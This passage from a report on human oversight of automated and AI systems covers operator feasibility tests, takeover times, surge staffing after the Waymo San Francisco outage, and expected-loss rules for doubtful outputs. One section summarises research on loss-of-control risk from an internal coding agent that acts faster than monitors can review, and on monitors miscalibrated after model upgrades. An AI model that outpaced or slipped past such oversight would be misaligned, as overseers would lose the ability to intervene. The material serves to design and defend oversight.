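The developer should attach the record to one version of the model and one set of sensors, because retraining can make the record out of date. Each monitor needs its own measured detection and false-alarm rates, preferably from outsiders that its designers didn't choose. Someone will have to revise the rows as evidence comes in from service. Where the monitor column is empty or the blind spot is large, the operator may be the only person who can notice the departure, and the developer should note this in the record before anyone assigns the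 job.

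## Choosing the operator's task and the fallback

A developer will be tempted to rely on the operator wherever the domain record shows no good monitor. Whether that works depends on the operator's task and on the time, information and power they have to do it. The organisation that uses the system (the deployer) therefore has to choose a task that a person can perform, and decide in advance what happens if there is no such task.

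### What each aim demands

Handover is the least demanding of the three aims that Gaube and colleagues distinguish, because the operator doesn't have to find one bad output among many good ones. But the operator must understand the current situation when taking over and still be able to do the job by hand.

To detect errors, the operator has to judge every case. They must be able to see evidence of an error, recognise the error, and have an action available that corrects it. Synergy also requires the operator to leave correct outputs alone, because overriding them adds new errors.

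A simple model shows how much restraint synergy takes. Suppose the system is right on a share a of its outputs. The operator corrects a share c of the wrong outputs and spoils a share r of the right ones. Then

joint accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)c

If a system is 95% accurate and its operator corrects 60% of its errors, the operator corrects 3 outputs in every 100. The operator improves on the system only by spoiling fewer than 3 of the 95 correct outputs, so r must stay below about 3.2%. If accuracy drops to 70% outside the validated domain, the same operator corrects 18 outputs in every 100 and improves on the system as long as r is below about 26%.

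Synergy also requires the pair to beat the person working alone. If that person would get 85% right without the system, r has to stay below 4.3% in the second case. Between 4.3% and 26%, the operator improves on the system but would do better with it switched off. A deployer who compares the pair only with the system would miss this. The model treats all errors as equal, so a deployer would still have to weight them by harm.

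### Bainbridge's ironies

Industrial plants gave operators similar tasks long before machine learning. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) used examples from process control and aircraft cockpits to argue that automation can expand the problems with the human operator instead of removing them. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, often with little support.

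Taking over in an emergency is one such task. Something is usually wrong with the process by then, so the operator needs more skill than usual, although skills fade when people don't use them. The operator also needs a sense of what the process is doing, which takes time to build up. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to act at once after hours of automatic running has very little information about what the process is doing.

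Watching for rare faults is no easier. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm therefore has to detect the faults, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators log the readings doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control.

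The most serious irony is that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to confirm that the computer is deciding well. Bainbridge argues that if human judgement wasn't adequate for making the decisions, the operator has no good basis for accepting or rejecting them and "has been given an impossible task". She also cites a 1980 study in which computer aid made overall performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

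This argument applies to some AI systems more than others. Companies often use AI because it is cheaper or quicker than a person, and some outputs are easier to check than to produce. A planner can check a proposed timetable for clashes much faster than they could write one. A risk score is harder to check because the operator may have nothing to compare it with until the outcome is known.

### Whether more automation makes failures worse

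Later experiments tested part of Bainbridge's argument. Researchers call the predicted pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The more of a task a machine does, the better the person and machine perform while it works, and the worse they perform when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend this prediction with a 2014 meta-analysis by members of the same group. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.)

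The meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of the work within a stage or also took on a later stage. The stages were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by automation and by performance. They then measured how well the two rankings matched, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical). The average was 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after a breakdown, in the nine experiments that made people resume the work by hand.

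The drop was much steeper, at −0.90, when the more automated system chose actions as well as analysing information. This is a good reason to be careful with automated recommendations, and it might lead a designer to have an AI system present its analysis and leave the choice to the operator. That is not a settled rule, because the figure comes from only two experiments and most of the 18 used students as participants.

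In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the prediction on expert operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator. A computerised procedure system, with four settings from manual to highly automated, helped the operators run tests on the plant's pressure relief system. In the failure trials, a valve did not close. The researchers found no significant difference between the settings in how well crews handled this, and one measure of situation awareness improved with more automation. They concluded that the lumberjack model has little to offer designers of complex systems.

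Wickens and colleagues object that the valve failed while the procedure system went on working, so the experiment did not test a failure of the aid itself. It also had no measure of routine performance for comparison. To measure awareness, the experimenters asked operators which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. With eight crews in each condition, the study may have been too small to detect a difference. The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of the loop at higher settings.

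The objection about the valve matters most for AI oversight. During a departure, the AI system's own outputs become unreliable, which is a different problem from a plant fault that an operator handles with a working aid. The nuclear study therefore doesn't refute the trade-off, although it suggests that more automation need not weaken people's response to faults outside the automation. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, so experimental data can't reliably predict performance in them. The meta-analysis can't settle this because only three of its experiments used experts, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect's relevance to real workplaces is an open question. A deployer will therefore have to measure how its own operators perform when its system is wrong.

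### A feasibility test

Gaube and colleagues list preconditions for monitoring and for intervention. The relevant cues must be available, and the person must detect them and interpret them correctly. The person must then be able to act, and a suitable action must exist. Before relying on an operator in a particular row of the domain record, a deployer can turn these preconditions into four questions:

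- Can the operator judge the output independently?
- Can they do it in time?
- Do they have the right information?
- Do they have the authority to act?

Independence means the operator has a way to find the answer without relying on the system. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, the user of an automated insulin pump can prick a finger to check the glucose sensor, or notice symptoms such as shakiness. The system's own explanation isn't an independent check, because a model can highlight a plausible part of an image and still be wrong about it.

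An operator can prevent a harm only if the total time needed to notice the problem, judge it and act is shorter than the time the harm takes to develop. If these steps take 20, 40 and 10 seconds, the operator can prevent a harm that develops in two minutes, but not one that develops in one minute. The total should include takeover times measured under difficult conditions. The insulin pump keeps adjusting the dose while its user sleeps, so without an alarm the user could take hours to notice a problem.

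Operators need information that distinguishes the departure from normal operation. In another of Gaube and colleagues' examples, an AI system scores recorded job interviews. Poor audio causes transcription errors, which can lower an applicant's score, especially if English isn't their first language. A hiring manager who sees only a low score can't tell whether it reflects a weak answer or poor audio. The manager needs the recording and a warning about the audio quality.

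Operators must be able in practice to use their formal authority to intervene. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward accepting AI outputs quickly. If operators miss a target every time they stop to check, they have a strong reason not to intervene, even though they are allowed to.

If the answer to any one question is "no", the deployer has to redesign the task or choose a fallback, because a good answer to another question doesn't make up for it. For example, an operator whose stop button doesn't work can't use even perfect information to stop the system.

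### When an answer is no

| Fallback | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Safe stop | Stopping is cheap and leaves nothing dangerous running | Some processes have no safe stopped state |
| Restricted mode | Test evidence supports a narrower use | Something has to trigger the switch |
| Second reviewer | The reviewer has separate evidence and enough time | Both reviewers may make the same error |
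| No deployment | No other fallback keeps the risk acceptable | The deployer gives up the system's benefits |

Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever shutdown is simple and cheap. An aircraft can't shut down in flight, so a person or an automatic system has to stabilise it. An operator can respond manually if the process can safely run for several minutes while they work out what is happening. If the process fails within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response. Where engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge says not to build the process.

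A restricted mode keeps the system running with less freedom. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that uses conformal prediction sets. The system acts on its own when the set contains one answer, and a person chooses when it contains several. For certain tasks, this made joint decisions more accurate. But the guarantee behind the sets does not hold outside the validated domain, so the system may act alone on a wrong answer there, or the person may get a set that lacks the right one. This design therefore needs a separate check on whether the input is familiar.

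A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers fail on different cases. If each catches 60% of errors independently, together they catch 84%. If the same AI output misleads both in the same way, they still catch only 60%. Each reviewer can also rely too much on the other. When Gaube and colleagues documented the roles in their hiring example, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse across two designated overseers.

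The decision not to deploy can apply to a single row of the domain record. For example, a hospital might use a tool for adults but not for children if the developer tested it only on adults.

### The radiologist

Gaube and colleagues examine a tool that looks for bleeding and other urgent findings in CT scans of the head. It flags suspicious scans, moves them up the reading queue, marks regions of the image and drafts a report. The radiologist can override any of this and signs the final report.

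For the marks on the image, most of the answers are good. The radiologist can read the scan without the tool and has the authority to correct the marks, but may not have enough time. Suppose an independent reading takes four minutes and 20 scans arrive each hour. One radiologist would need 80 minutes to read each hour's scans, so on some of them the radiologist will only glance at whatever the tool marked, and those judgements will no longer be independent.

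An AI tool's output can sway people's judgement. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a crossover study of 40 clinicians who diagnosed torn knee ligaments from MRI scans. Automation bias, the tendency to adopt a machine's answer instead of checking it, accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help. This doesn't mean that the help increased total errors, but it does suggest that radiologists should form an opinion before they see the tool's output, which uses up some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

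The reading queue fails the test because, if the tool misses a bleed, the scan keeps its ordinary place and the radiologist can't judge an image they haven't opened. A scan that never reaches the AI server may also appear without a flag, just like one the tool has cleared. A restricted mode would deal with both problems. The tool could move scans forward, but every emergency scan would have a fixed maximum waiting time, and the display would distinguish "nothing found" from "not analysed".

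A single radiologist may also miss a departure that affects many scans slightly, such as a change of scanner settings. Gaube and colleagues assign the detection of such departures to senior radiologists and safety staff, who follow trends across cases. A clinical lead can then suspend the tool for the affected uses. Suspension is a safe fallback that causes little disruption, provided that the department still has enough radiologists to read every scan unaided.

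### The grid operator

A grid operator can't stop the process in the same way, because the resulting blackout would itself do harm. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) matches the human role to the speed and consequences of each decision. Automation handles load balancing, which happens in milliseconds, too fast for people. In steady operation, a person supervises the system and can override it. The system needs a person's approval before it restores service or reconfigures the network. In a crisis, people set the goals, the safety limits and the points at which the system must hand a decision to them. The scheme shows that one grid needs several kinds of oversight at once, but Sharma and Pursiainen based it on the literature and didn't test it on operators.

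Suppose an AI system recommends which lines to switch after a storm. The operator can judge the recommendation independently if the control room has a conventional power-flow calculation that doesn't use the AI system's forecasts. There is enough time if the calculation takes two minutes and the decision can wait ten. But the operator may lack information if the storm has knocked out sensors. The AI system and the conventional calculation would then be missing the same readings, so their agreement would prove little, and the operator might have to send a crew to look. Sharma and Pursiainen also warn that a continuous stream of alerts can overload people. The operator has the authority for routine switching, but someone with political and legal accountability may need to choose which districts lose power.

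If power lines start to trip one after another within seconds, waiting for approval only causes delay. The fallback then has to be automatic protection that doesn't depend on the AI system. Once it has stabilised the network, the operator can go back to approving each step of the restoration.

### Approving an agent's actions or interrupting them

Sharma and Pursiainen consider the difference between approving an action beforehand and supervising with the power to override crucial. This difference also matters for AI agents, which may ask for permission before each action or carry on while a person watches and can interrupt them.

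Requiring approval lets the operator stop a harmful action before it happens, if they recognise it. But if an agent takes 200 actions and each review takes 15 seconds, the operator spends 50 minutes on approvals. Nearly all of those actions may be harmless, and Bainbridge expects attention to fail under such conditions. Fifteen seconds may also be too short to judge a command that starts a long script, which would leave the operator with formal authority but no independent judgement.

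Interrupting an agent takes less effort than approving its actions, but it works only if the operator can notice a problem and stop the agent before the harm occurs. An operator who reads the agent's log every five minutes can stop a badly written report before anybody sends it, but not a database deletion that takes two seconds. Interrupting therefore suits actions that cause harm slowly or can be undone, and approval suits actions that are both serious and irreversible.

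A deployer can combine the two. If only five of the 200 actions send money, delete records or publish something, the person can spend two minutes on each and finish in ten minutes. Ordinary software outside the agent should decide which actions need approval, because the agent's risk judgments may be wrong during a departure. The person also needs to see the steps that led to a request, because reading a confidential file and posting a summary may each look harmless but together leak the file.

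Gaube and colleagues say that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, and that such systems may need limits built in before deployment. If a hundred agents each make five requests an hour and each review takes two minutes, reviewing one hour's requests takes nearly 17 hours of operator time.

### Oversight on paper

A deployer may appoint an overseer even after failing the feasibility test. Ben Green, a critic of oversight requirements, examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Green and others argue, in Sterz and colleagues' summary, that policies rely on people to correct flawed systems despite little evidence that people can do so reliably. People accept wrong outputs and override right ones, and training or confidence scores have helped inconsistently. Requiring a human overseer may therefore legitimise an imperfect system without making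 it safer. Green wants institutions to show that people can oversee a system before relying on that oversight. Gaube and colleagues add that an organisation may blame the overseer for failures that its designers or managers caused.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, since operators have caught automated errors in some studies. They argue that oversight is effective when the overseer meets four conditions. Causal power is the ability to change what the system does or its consequences. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the risk and how to reduce it. Self-control includes being able to stay attentive, which a very dull job can prevent. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. The first three conditions also make the overseer morally responsible for the result, so on this view it is wrong to blame an overseer who had no real means of preventing the harm.

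This reply explains when oversight should work but doesn't show how often workplaces meet those conditions. It is also compatible with Green's demand for evidence, which seems right for high-risk systems because an organisation chart may not show whether an overseer is effective.

The EU AI Act turns some of these conditions into legal duties. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to learn what the system can and can't do, read its outputs correctly, guard against automation bias, reject or replace an output, and halt the system. Under Article 26, deployers must give the oversight role to competent, trained staff with enough authority. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, points out that a regulator can easily see whether a company has assigned and trained someone, but not whether that person could catch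 an error.

As of October 2026, these duties don't yet apply. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and education. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, which fall under Annex I. Bauer argues that until late 2027, only contracts can settle whether the human fallback is real. A hospital or grid company that buys a system before then could ask the supplier for evidence on each of the four questions and make payment depend on it.

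## Planning time and staffing for a departure

An operator who can handle one departure may still fail in practice if the alert comes too late or hundreds of other requests arrive with it. Before assigning the job, a deployer needs to work out how long one response takes from start to finish and how many responses may be needed at once.

### A time budget for one response

A response has six stages. A monitor or a person detects the problem, and an alert reaches the operator. The operator regains awareness of the situation, decides what to do and acts. The action then takes time to have an effect. The operator has enough time only if

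detection + alert + awareness + decision + action + effect < time to harm

Suppose a car is driving itself at 108 km/h, or 30 metres a second, towards a stationary lorry 200 metres ahead.

| Stage | What happens | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The system recognises that it can't handle the obstacle | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Alert | A warning sounds and the driver hears it | 0.2 s | 6 m |
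| Awareness | The driver looks up and finds the lorry | 1.5 s | 45 m |
| Decision | The driver chooses to brake | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Action | The driver's foot reaches the pedal | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Effect | The car brakes to a stop | 5 s | 75 m |

Distances are easier to compare than times here, because braking delays the car's arrival at the lorry. The car needs 171 metres to stop, which leaves 29 to spare. Detection and braking take 90 of the 171 metres, so a budget based only on the driver's 2.7 seconds would leave out more than half the distance. A driver who takes 1.3 seconds longer starts braking 65 metres from the lorry and hits it at about 40 km/h.

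### How long drivers take to resume control

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Each study measured the time from a takeover request or a critical event on the road until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 average times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

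Part of this range reflects how much time the drivers had. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown. When researchers compared long and short time budgets within one study, drivers with more time took over 1.35 seconds later on average. Drivers with time to spare may check their mirrors or adjust their seat first, so a slow takeover can mean the driver was being careful.

Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds, which is enough to cause the collision in the lorry example. Drivers were a full second faster on their second takeover than on their first. Most of the studies tested the same people under several conditions, so the averages include many practised responses. A driver who hasn't had to take over in months is more like a first-time participant, and may be slower than the averages suggest.

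A driver who reacts quickly doesn't necessarily take over well. Many studies counted a driver as having taken over once they turned the steering wheel two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way down. A startled driver can do either without understanding the situation. Zhang and colleagues note that several studies found fast but hazardous braking or steering when drivers had little time or a heavy mental load. The reported averages also leave out drivers who never reacted, and only five of the studies used a real car.

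For these reasons, the researchers decline to recommend a generic safe time budget. Crashes depend on the slowest responses, which an average doesn't show. The researchers also found that times varied more between drivers in conditions with longer average times. In the lorry example, suppose drivers take 2.7 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds and a longer tail on the slow side (a lognormal distribution). About one driver in six would take more than 3.7 seconds and hit the lorry, although the average driver stops well short of it. A deployer should set the budget from a slow percentile of the time taken for the whole response, measured in people who aren't expecting the alert.

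### Slowing a system that outruns its operators

An AI agent can complete a harmful action before anyone reads the alert. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examined this problem for a coding agent inside an AI company. They used public documents to model a generic company and derived rules for keeping the agent under control.

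One of these rules requires that the agent act no faster than it can be overseen. For any safety-relevant action, people and monitors must be able to detect a problem and intervene before the agent finishes. If they can't, the system must detect that oversight is lagging and either slow the agent down or hold back its outputs until oversight catches up. If harm has already occurred, the company must halt the agent, audit everything it did while oversight lagged and change the design before restarting it.

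According to Carlucci and colleagues, OpenAI reported a 30-minute delay in reviewing the activity of its internal coding agents. If an agent could merge a change into the company's code after five minutes, the change would be live for 25 minutes before the review. The company could close this gap by holding every change until the review is complete, but each change would then take at least half an hour.

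Carlucci and colleagues also describe how a stop command can arrive too late. The warning may sit in a queue, or the person who sees it may need approval from someone else. A better monitor doesn't shorten the wait for approval, so the deployer has to give the operator on duty the authority to stop the agent.

Holding outputs back works for short bursts but not for a lasting overload. If an agent produces 60 changes an hour and a reviewer can check 20, the backlog grows by 40 an hour. After eight hours, 320 changes are waiting, which would take the reviewer 16 hours to check. The only lasting remedies are to slow the agent to 20 changes an hour or add reviewers.

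Carlucci and colleagues derived the rule by reasoning backwards from a hazard, but they haven't confirmed that the hazard occurs in practice. Its arithmetic applies to any system, but the consequences of waiting vary. A code change can usually wait in a queue without harming anyone, whereas a car waiting in the middle of a junction blocks traffic.

### Why departures come together

One outside event can put every unit outside its validated domain at once, so average demand, a common starting point for staffing plans, is a poor guide to departures. Fog can affect every car on a coast, and a storm can disrupt sensors across a whole power network. Carlucci and colleagues describe a model upgrade that changes the behaviour of every AI agent overnight, while the monitors are still calibrated to the old model.

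A hospital could have the same problem after a software update to its scanners. Suppose a monitor normally flags 5% of 200 daily scans, including false alarms, for an extra four-minute check. These checks take 40 minutes a day. If the update changes the images enough for the monitor to flag 60% of them, the checks take eight hours a day.

When units run into trouble independently, busy and quiet moments largely cancel out across a big fleet, so each additional unit needs less spare capacity than the last. An event that affects all the units at once removes this benefit because they all need help at the same time. Months of smooth operation therefore don't show that staffing is adequate for such an event. The event may also leave fewer operators available, for example if a storm keeps staff at home or cuts their network connection to the units.

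### A worked queue

In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 driverless vehicles, each vehicle asks a remote operator for help once every ten hours on an ordinary day, and each request takes one minute on average. The fleet generates 100 requests an hour. Four operators can answer 240, so they are busy about 42% of the time. A standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive independently and vary in length, puts the average wait at under three seconds. Four operators can answer 40 requests in ten minutes, and more than 40 would arrive in a ten-minute period only about once in 50 years.

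Now suppose that a power cut makes every vehicle ask once every 30 minutes.

| | Ordinary day | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per hour | 100 | 2,000 |
| Requests four operators can answer per hour | 240 | 240 |
| Requests in ten minutes | 17 | 333 |
| Answered in those ten minutes | 17 | 40 |
| Still waiting | Almost none | 293 |
| Wait for the last in line | Seconds | 73 minutes |

The last vehicle waits over an hour even if no other vehicle asks for help after the first ten minutes.

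This calculation assumes, among other simplifications, that vehicles keep generating requests at the same rate while they wait in the queue. If waiting vehicles make no new requests, about 250 are waiting after ten minutes instead of 293, and the last one still waits about an hour. In a long power cut, the queue would keep growing until about 880 of the 1,000 vehicles were stuck.

Other simplifications make the example too optimistic. Unfamiliar situations probably take longer than a minute, and operators make mistakes and get tired. The example also treats vehicles as independent once they have stopped, although one stopped vehicle can block others. Its operators handle requests in order of arrival, so a car blocking an ambulance gets no priority over one on an empty street.

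If each vehicle sends a request every T minutes and each request takes s minutes to handle, c operators working without pause can support at most cT/s vehicles. For the four operators in the example, that limit is 2,400 vehicles on an ordinary day but only 120 during the power cut.

### The San Francisco outage

An overload of this kind occurred on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had hundreds of vehicles in the city. Fortune reported that some stopped at dark traffic lights with hazard lights blinking, and others stopped in the middle of junctions. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

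Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its vehicles treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the blackout caused a spike in these requests and then a backlog. Some vehicles added to the congestion because answers were delayed. Waymo said it had introduced the checks out of caution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

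After a hearing on 2 March 2026, SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported that over 1,500 Waymo vehicles had stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63 cases, and first responders handled at least two of these. At least three vehicles directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

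The figure of 1,500 probably counts stops, not vehicles. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reported that Waymo's data listed 1,593 stoppages, but a company spokesperson said just over 800 of its vehicles had entered the affected area. If both numbers are right, some vehicles stopped more than once. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) says the stoppages lasted two minutes or more. It also gives Waymo's count of retrievals, which is close to the city's: 62 by the company's roadside staff or tow trucks, and two vehicles that first responders moved.

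The 7,000 crossings and the 1,593 stoppages are compatible because the vehicles could handle most dark signals, but a small share of uncertain cases overloaded the people answering them. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the outage looked like a failure of operational management rather than of the driving software.

The blackout also overloaded Waymo's hotline for first responders. City emergency staff called it 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo acknowledged at the hearing that the surge in assistance requests had delayed answers on this line too. Firefighters therefore had trouble reaching the company when its vehicles were most likely to be in their way. A 2024 state law required companies to connect such calls to a person within 30 seconds from July 2026.

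### What Waymo disclosed about staffing

In February 2026, two months after the outage, Waymo's *Advice, not control* reported about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. The assistants answer requests from the vehicles but don't watch them continuously, and a vehicle can accept or reject their advice. The typical one-way connection delay is 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. These figures exclude the wait for a free assistant, which caused the trouble in San Francisco.

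Waymo's figures give about 43 vehicles per assistant, compared with 250 per operator in the worked queue example. This ratio alone can't show whether a service will cope with a blackout, because that also depends on how often vehicles need help, how long each request takes and how many assistants can switch to the affected city. The figure of 70 assistants dates from February and covers every city Waymo served, so it doesn't establish how many people were on duty on the night of the outage.

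At the hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long disabled vehicles had obstructed traffic or when the company would increase its capacity to respond. According to SFCTA, they also withheld the ratio of remote operators to vehicles, although Waymo had already published both fleet-wide numbers. KQED reported that the company couldn't say how many extra staff it had hired for surges. In January, Waymo had refused to disclose its stoppage data during a state proceeding, claiming it was a trade secret.

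Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven driverless-vehicle companies in Senator Edward Markey's inquiry disclosed how often their remote assistants intervene. Without that number and the average length of a request, outsiders can't calculate how many vehicles a company's staff could support in an emergency.

### Planning for the surge

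A deployer can start with the worst shared event it considers plausible, estimate how many requests would result, and compare that with how many the available staff can handle. If the staff can't keep up, the deployer can add operators, reduce requests, run fewer vehicles or make waiting safe.

Staffing for the peak is expensive. The imaginary fleet would need 34 operators at work during the power cut instead of four. Aurora, a driverless-truck company, runs 12-hour shifts that average 42 hours a week per person. On that schedule, keeping four desks staffed around the clock takes 16 people, before leave and sickness, and 34 desks take 136. Staff on call cost less but take time to start. If they needed half an hour to log in, about 560 vehicles would be waiting by then.

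Prioritising requests helps direct scarce staff to the right vehicles. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators may need to free particular vehicles first. He also speculates that poor sorting of requests could compound delays beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause. Waymo told the city that it had created a triage system for operational problems and trained more of its hotline dispatchers. Triage can get an ambulance through sooner, but it doesn't increase the number of requests staff can answer.

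Waymo's main technical change reduces the number of requests. The company said it was giving its vehicles information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". In the worked example, four operators could keep up only if each vehicle made a request no more than once every 250 minutes, instead of every 30. But fewer requests also mean fewer human checks in unusual conditions. The change is safe only if the vehicles can judge those junctions correctly on their own, and Waymo's announcement gives no test results to show that they can.

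To run fewer vehicles, a company has to decide in advance when to stop. Koopman argues that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its vehicles started having problems. Waymo told the hearing that it had wanted riders to reach their destinations, and that the utility's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic. The worked queue supports Koopman on timing, since a large backlog can form within ten minutes. A company could address Waymo's reasonable concern for riders by letting current trips finish while refusing new ones in the affected area. An automatic rule could do this when, for example, the wait for an assistant passes two minutes. That would be much quicker than waiting for managers to judge how long a blackout will last.

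The remaining option is to make sure a vehicle can wait for help without causing harm. Aurora (2026) told Senator Markey that if no assistant answers, its trucks carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. The company was describing its design rather than reporting test results, and a city street may have nowhere to pull over. Smith argues that a vehicle that pauses in an active lane while it waits for help may not deserve the level 4 label, which implies that a vehicle can reach a safe state on its own. If every vehicle could reach a safe place before waiting, a backlog of requests for help would delay riders but wouldn't block ambulances.

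## Judging an output when the model may be outside its domain

Even with enough time and few enough requests, an operator has to decide what to do with each doubtful output. Alarms and test results help, but they don't establish whether a particular output is wrong. The operator needs a method that doesn't start from the system's answer, and a rough idea of how the harm from a mistake compares with the effort of a check.

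### Four steps

First, the operator forms an independent view before seeing the output. A grid engineer might write down a rough figure for tomorrow's peak demand before opening the forecast. If the engineer expected 900 megawatts and the forecast is 620, the gap needs explaining. An engineer who read 620 first could easily find reasons to believe it. Stadelmann and colleagues list this pull towards a first figure, called anchoring, among the biases that affect even experts under uncertainty.

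Next, the operator asks what has changed since testing. The supplement to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* gives hospitals a checklist of possible changes, such as new types of device feeding data to the model. Its example is a hip-fracture model that relied on particular X-ray scanners and technicians. A radiologist who knows that the department has just replaced a scanner has reason to doubt the model's next outputs, even if every image looks normal. The supplement also recommends that frontline staff have a way to report a suspected change for formal review.

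Working out how new inputs differ from the training data is slow without a list of known changes. In a user study in *Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data* (2021), participants had 10 to 20 minutes and purpose-built software to find how a set of pictures differed from the training images, in features such as hats and facial hair. A radiologist with a scan to read every few minutes can't do this, so somebody else has to keep a short, current list.

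The third step is to check evidence that the model didn't use. Running the same model again, or looking again at the same image, may repeat the same error, so a crude cue from a separate source can be more useful than a precise one from the same sensor. Stadelmann and colleagues imagine a rescue team that must decide whether a wounded person is the missing soldier and whether the scene is an ambush. The AI system supplies biometric matches and an assessment of the surroundings, but it may have no access to other cues, such as smell.

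Finally, the operator accepts the output, checks it further, restricts its use or stops. Restricting its use might mean using a forecast to put a repair crew on standby but not to switch a power line.

These steps take minutes. If a system acts faster than that, the deployer has to work through them in advance and turn the result into a rule, such as a safe stop whenever it is both dark and raining.

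### A familiar pattern with a new meaning

In a hypothetical military example from Stadelmann and colleagues, an AI system ranks possible targets by their resemblance to sites linked to hostile activity in earlier conflicts. It gives one site a high confidence score because its features match closely. But after the training data were collected, civilians began to use sites with these features for logistics.

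An operator following the sequence would first write down what recent local reports say about the site. The operator would then ask what has changed, which would bring up the civilian logistics work. Next, the operator could look for evidence outside the model's inputs, perhaps by asking an aid organisation whose lorries they are. Another satellite image of the same lorries would add little, because it would only confirm a pattern that nobody disputes. Since an attack can't be undone, the operator should take the site off the target list while analysts investigate.

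A novelty monitor would probably not raise an alert in this case, because the input closely resembles the training data. Spotting the problem depends mostly on local knowledge, although Stadelmann and colleagues use the example to support their case for operators who understand the model. An operator who understood machine learning perfectly but did not know about the civilian lorries would have no specific reason to doubt this site. Understanding the model still helps, because it stops the operator from treating a high score as evidence about the present. An organisation that teaches its operators about models but moves them to a new region every month may therefore gain little.

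### Putting losses on the choice

Suppose a wrong output costs 1,000, in whatever unit the deployer uses. A check costs 5 and catches 80% of errors, and stopping costs 100. If the output is wrong with probability p, the expected losses are:

- accept: 1,000p
- check: 5 + 0.2 × 1,000p = 5 + 200p
- stop: 100

Checking has a lower expected loss than accepting when 5 + 200p is less than 1,000p, which means p is above 0.625%. Stopping has a lower expected loss than checking when 5 + 200p is more than 100, which means p is above 47.5%.

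| Probability of error | Accept | Check | Stop | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 5.2 | 100 | Accept |
| 1% | 10 | 7 | 100 | Check |
| 10% | 100 | 25 | 100 | Check |
| 30% | 300 | 65 | 100 | Check |
| 60% | 600 | 125 | 100 | Stop |

The thresholds for checking and for stopping both depend on how many errors the check catches. If it catches only 40%, checking is worthwhile when the probability of error is above 1.25%, and stopping is better above about 16%. Without a check, the operator should stop above 10%. So if a storm knocks out the sensors needed for a check, the operator has reason to stop at a lower probability of error, even if the model is no worse than before.

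Restricting the output can have a lower expected loss than either checking or stopping. Suppose a restriction causes a loss of 40 but limits the damage from a wrong output to 100, so the expected loss is 40 + 100p, where p is the probability that the output is wrong. Restricting then has the lowest expected loss when p is between 35% and 60%, and stopping is the best choice only above 60%.

The basic calculation assumes that a check never rejects a correct output. If a check wrongly rejects 5% of correct outputs, with a loss of 100 each time, the threshold for checking roughly doubles, to 1.2%. The calculation also puts every harm on one scale. That is reasonable for a mistaken demand forecast but hard to defend for an attack on civilians, where a fixed rule may be better than assigning the harm a number.

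### Why the tested error rate no longer supplies the probability

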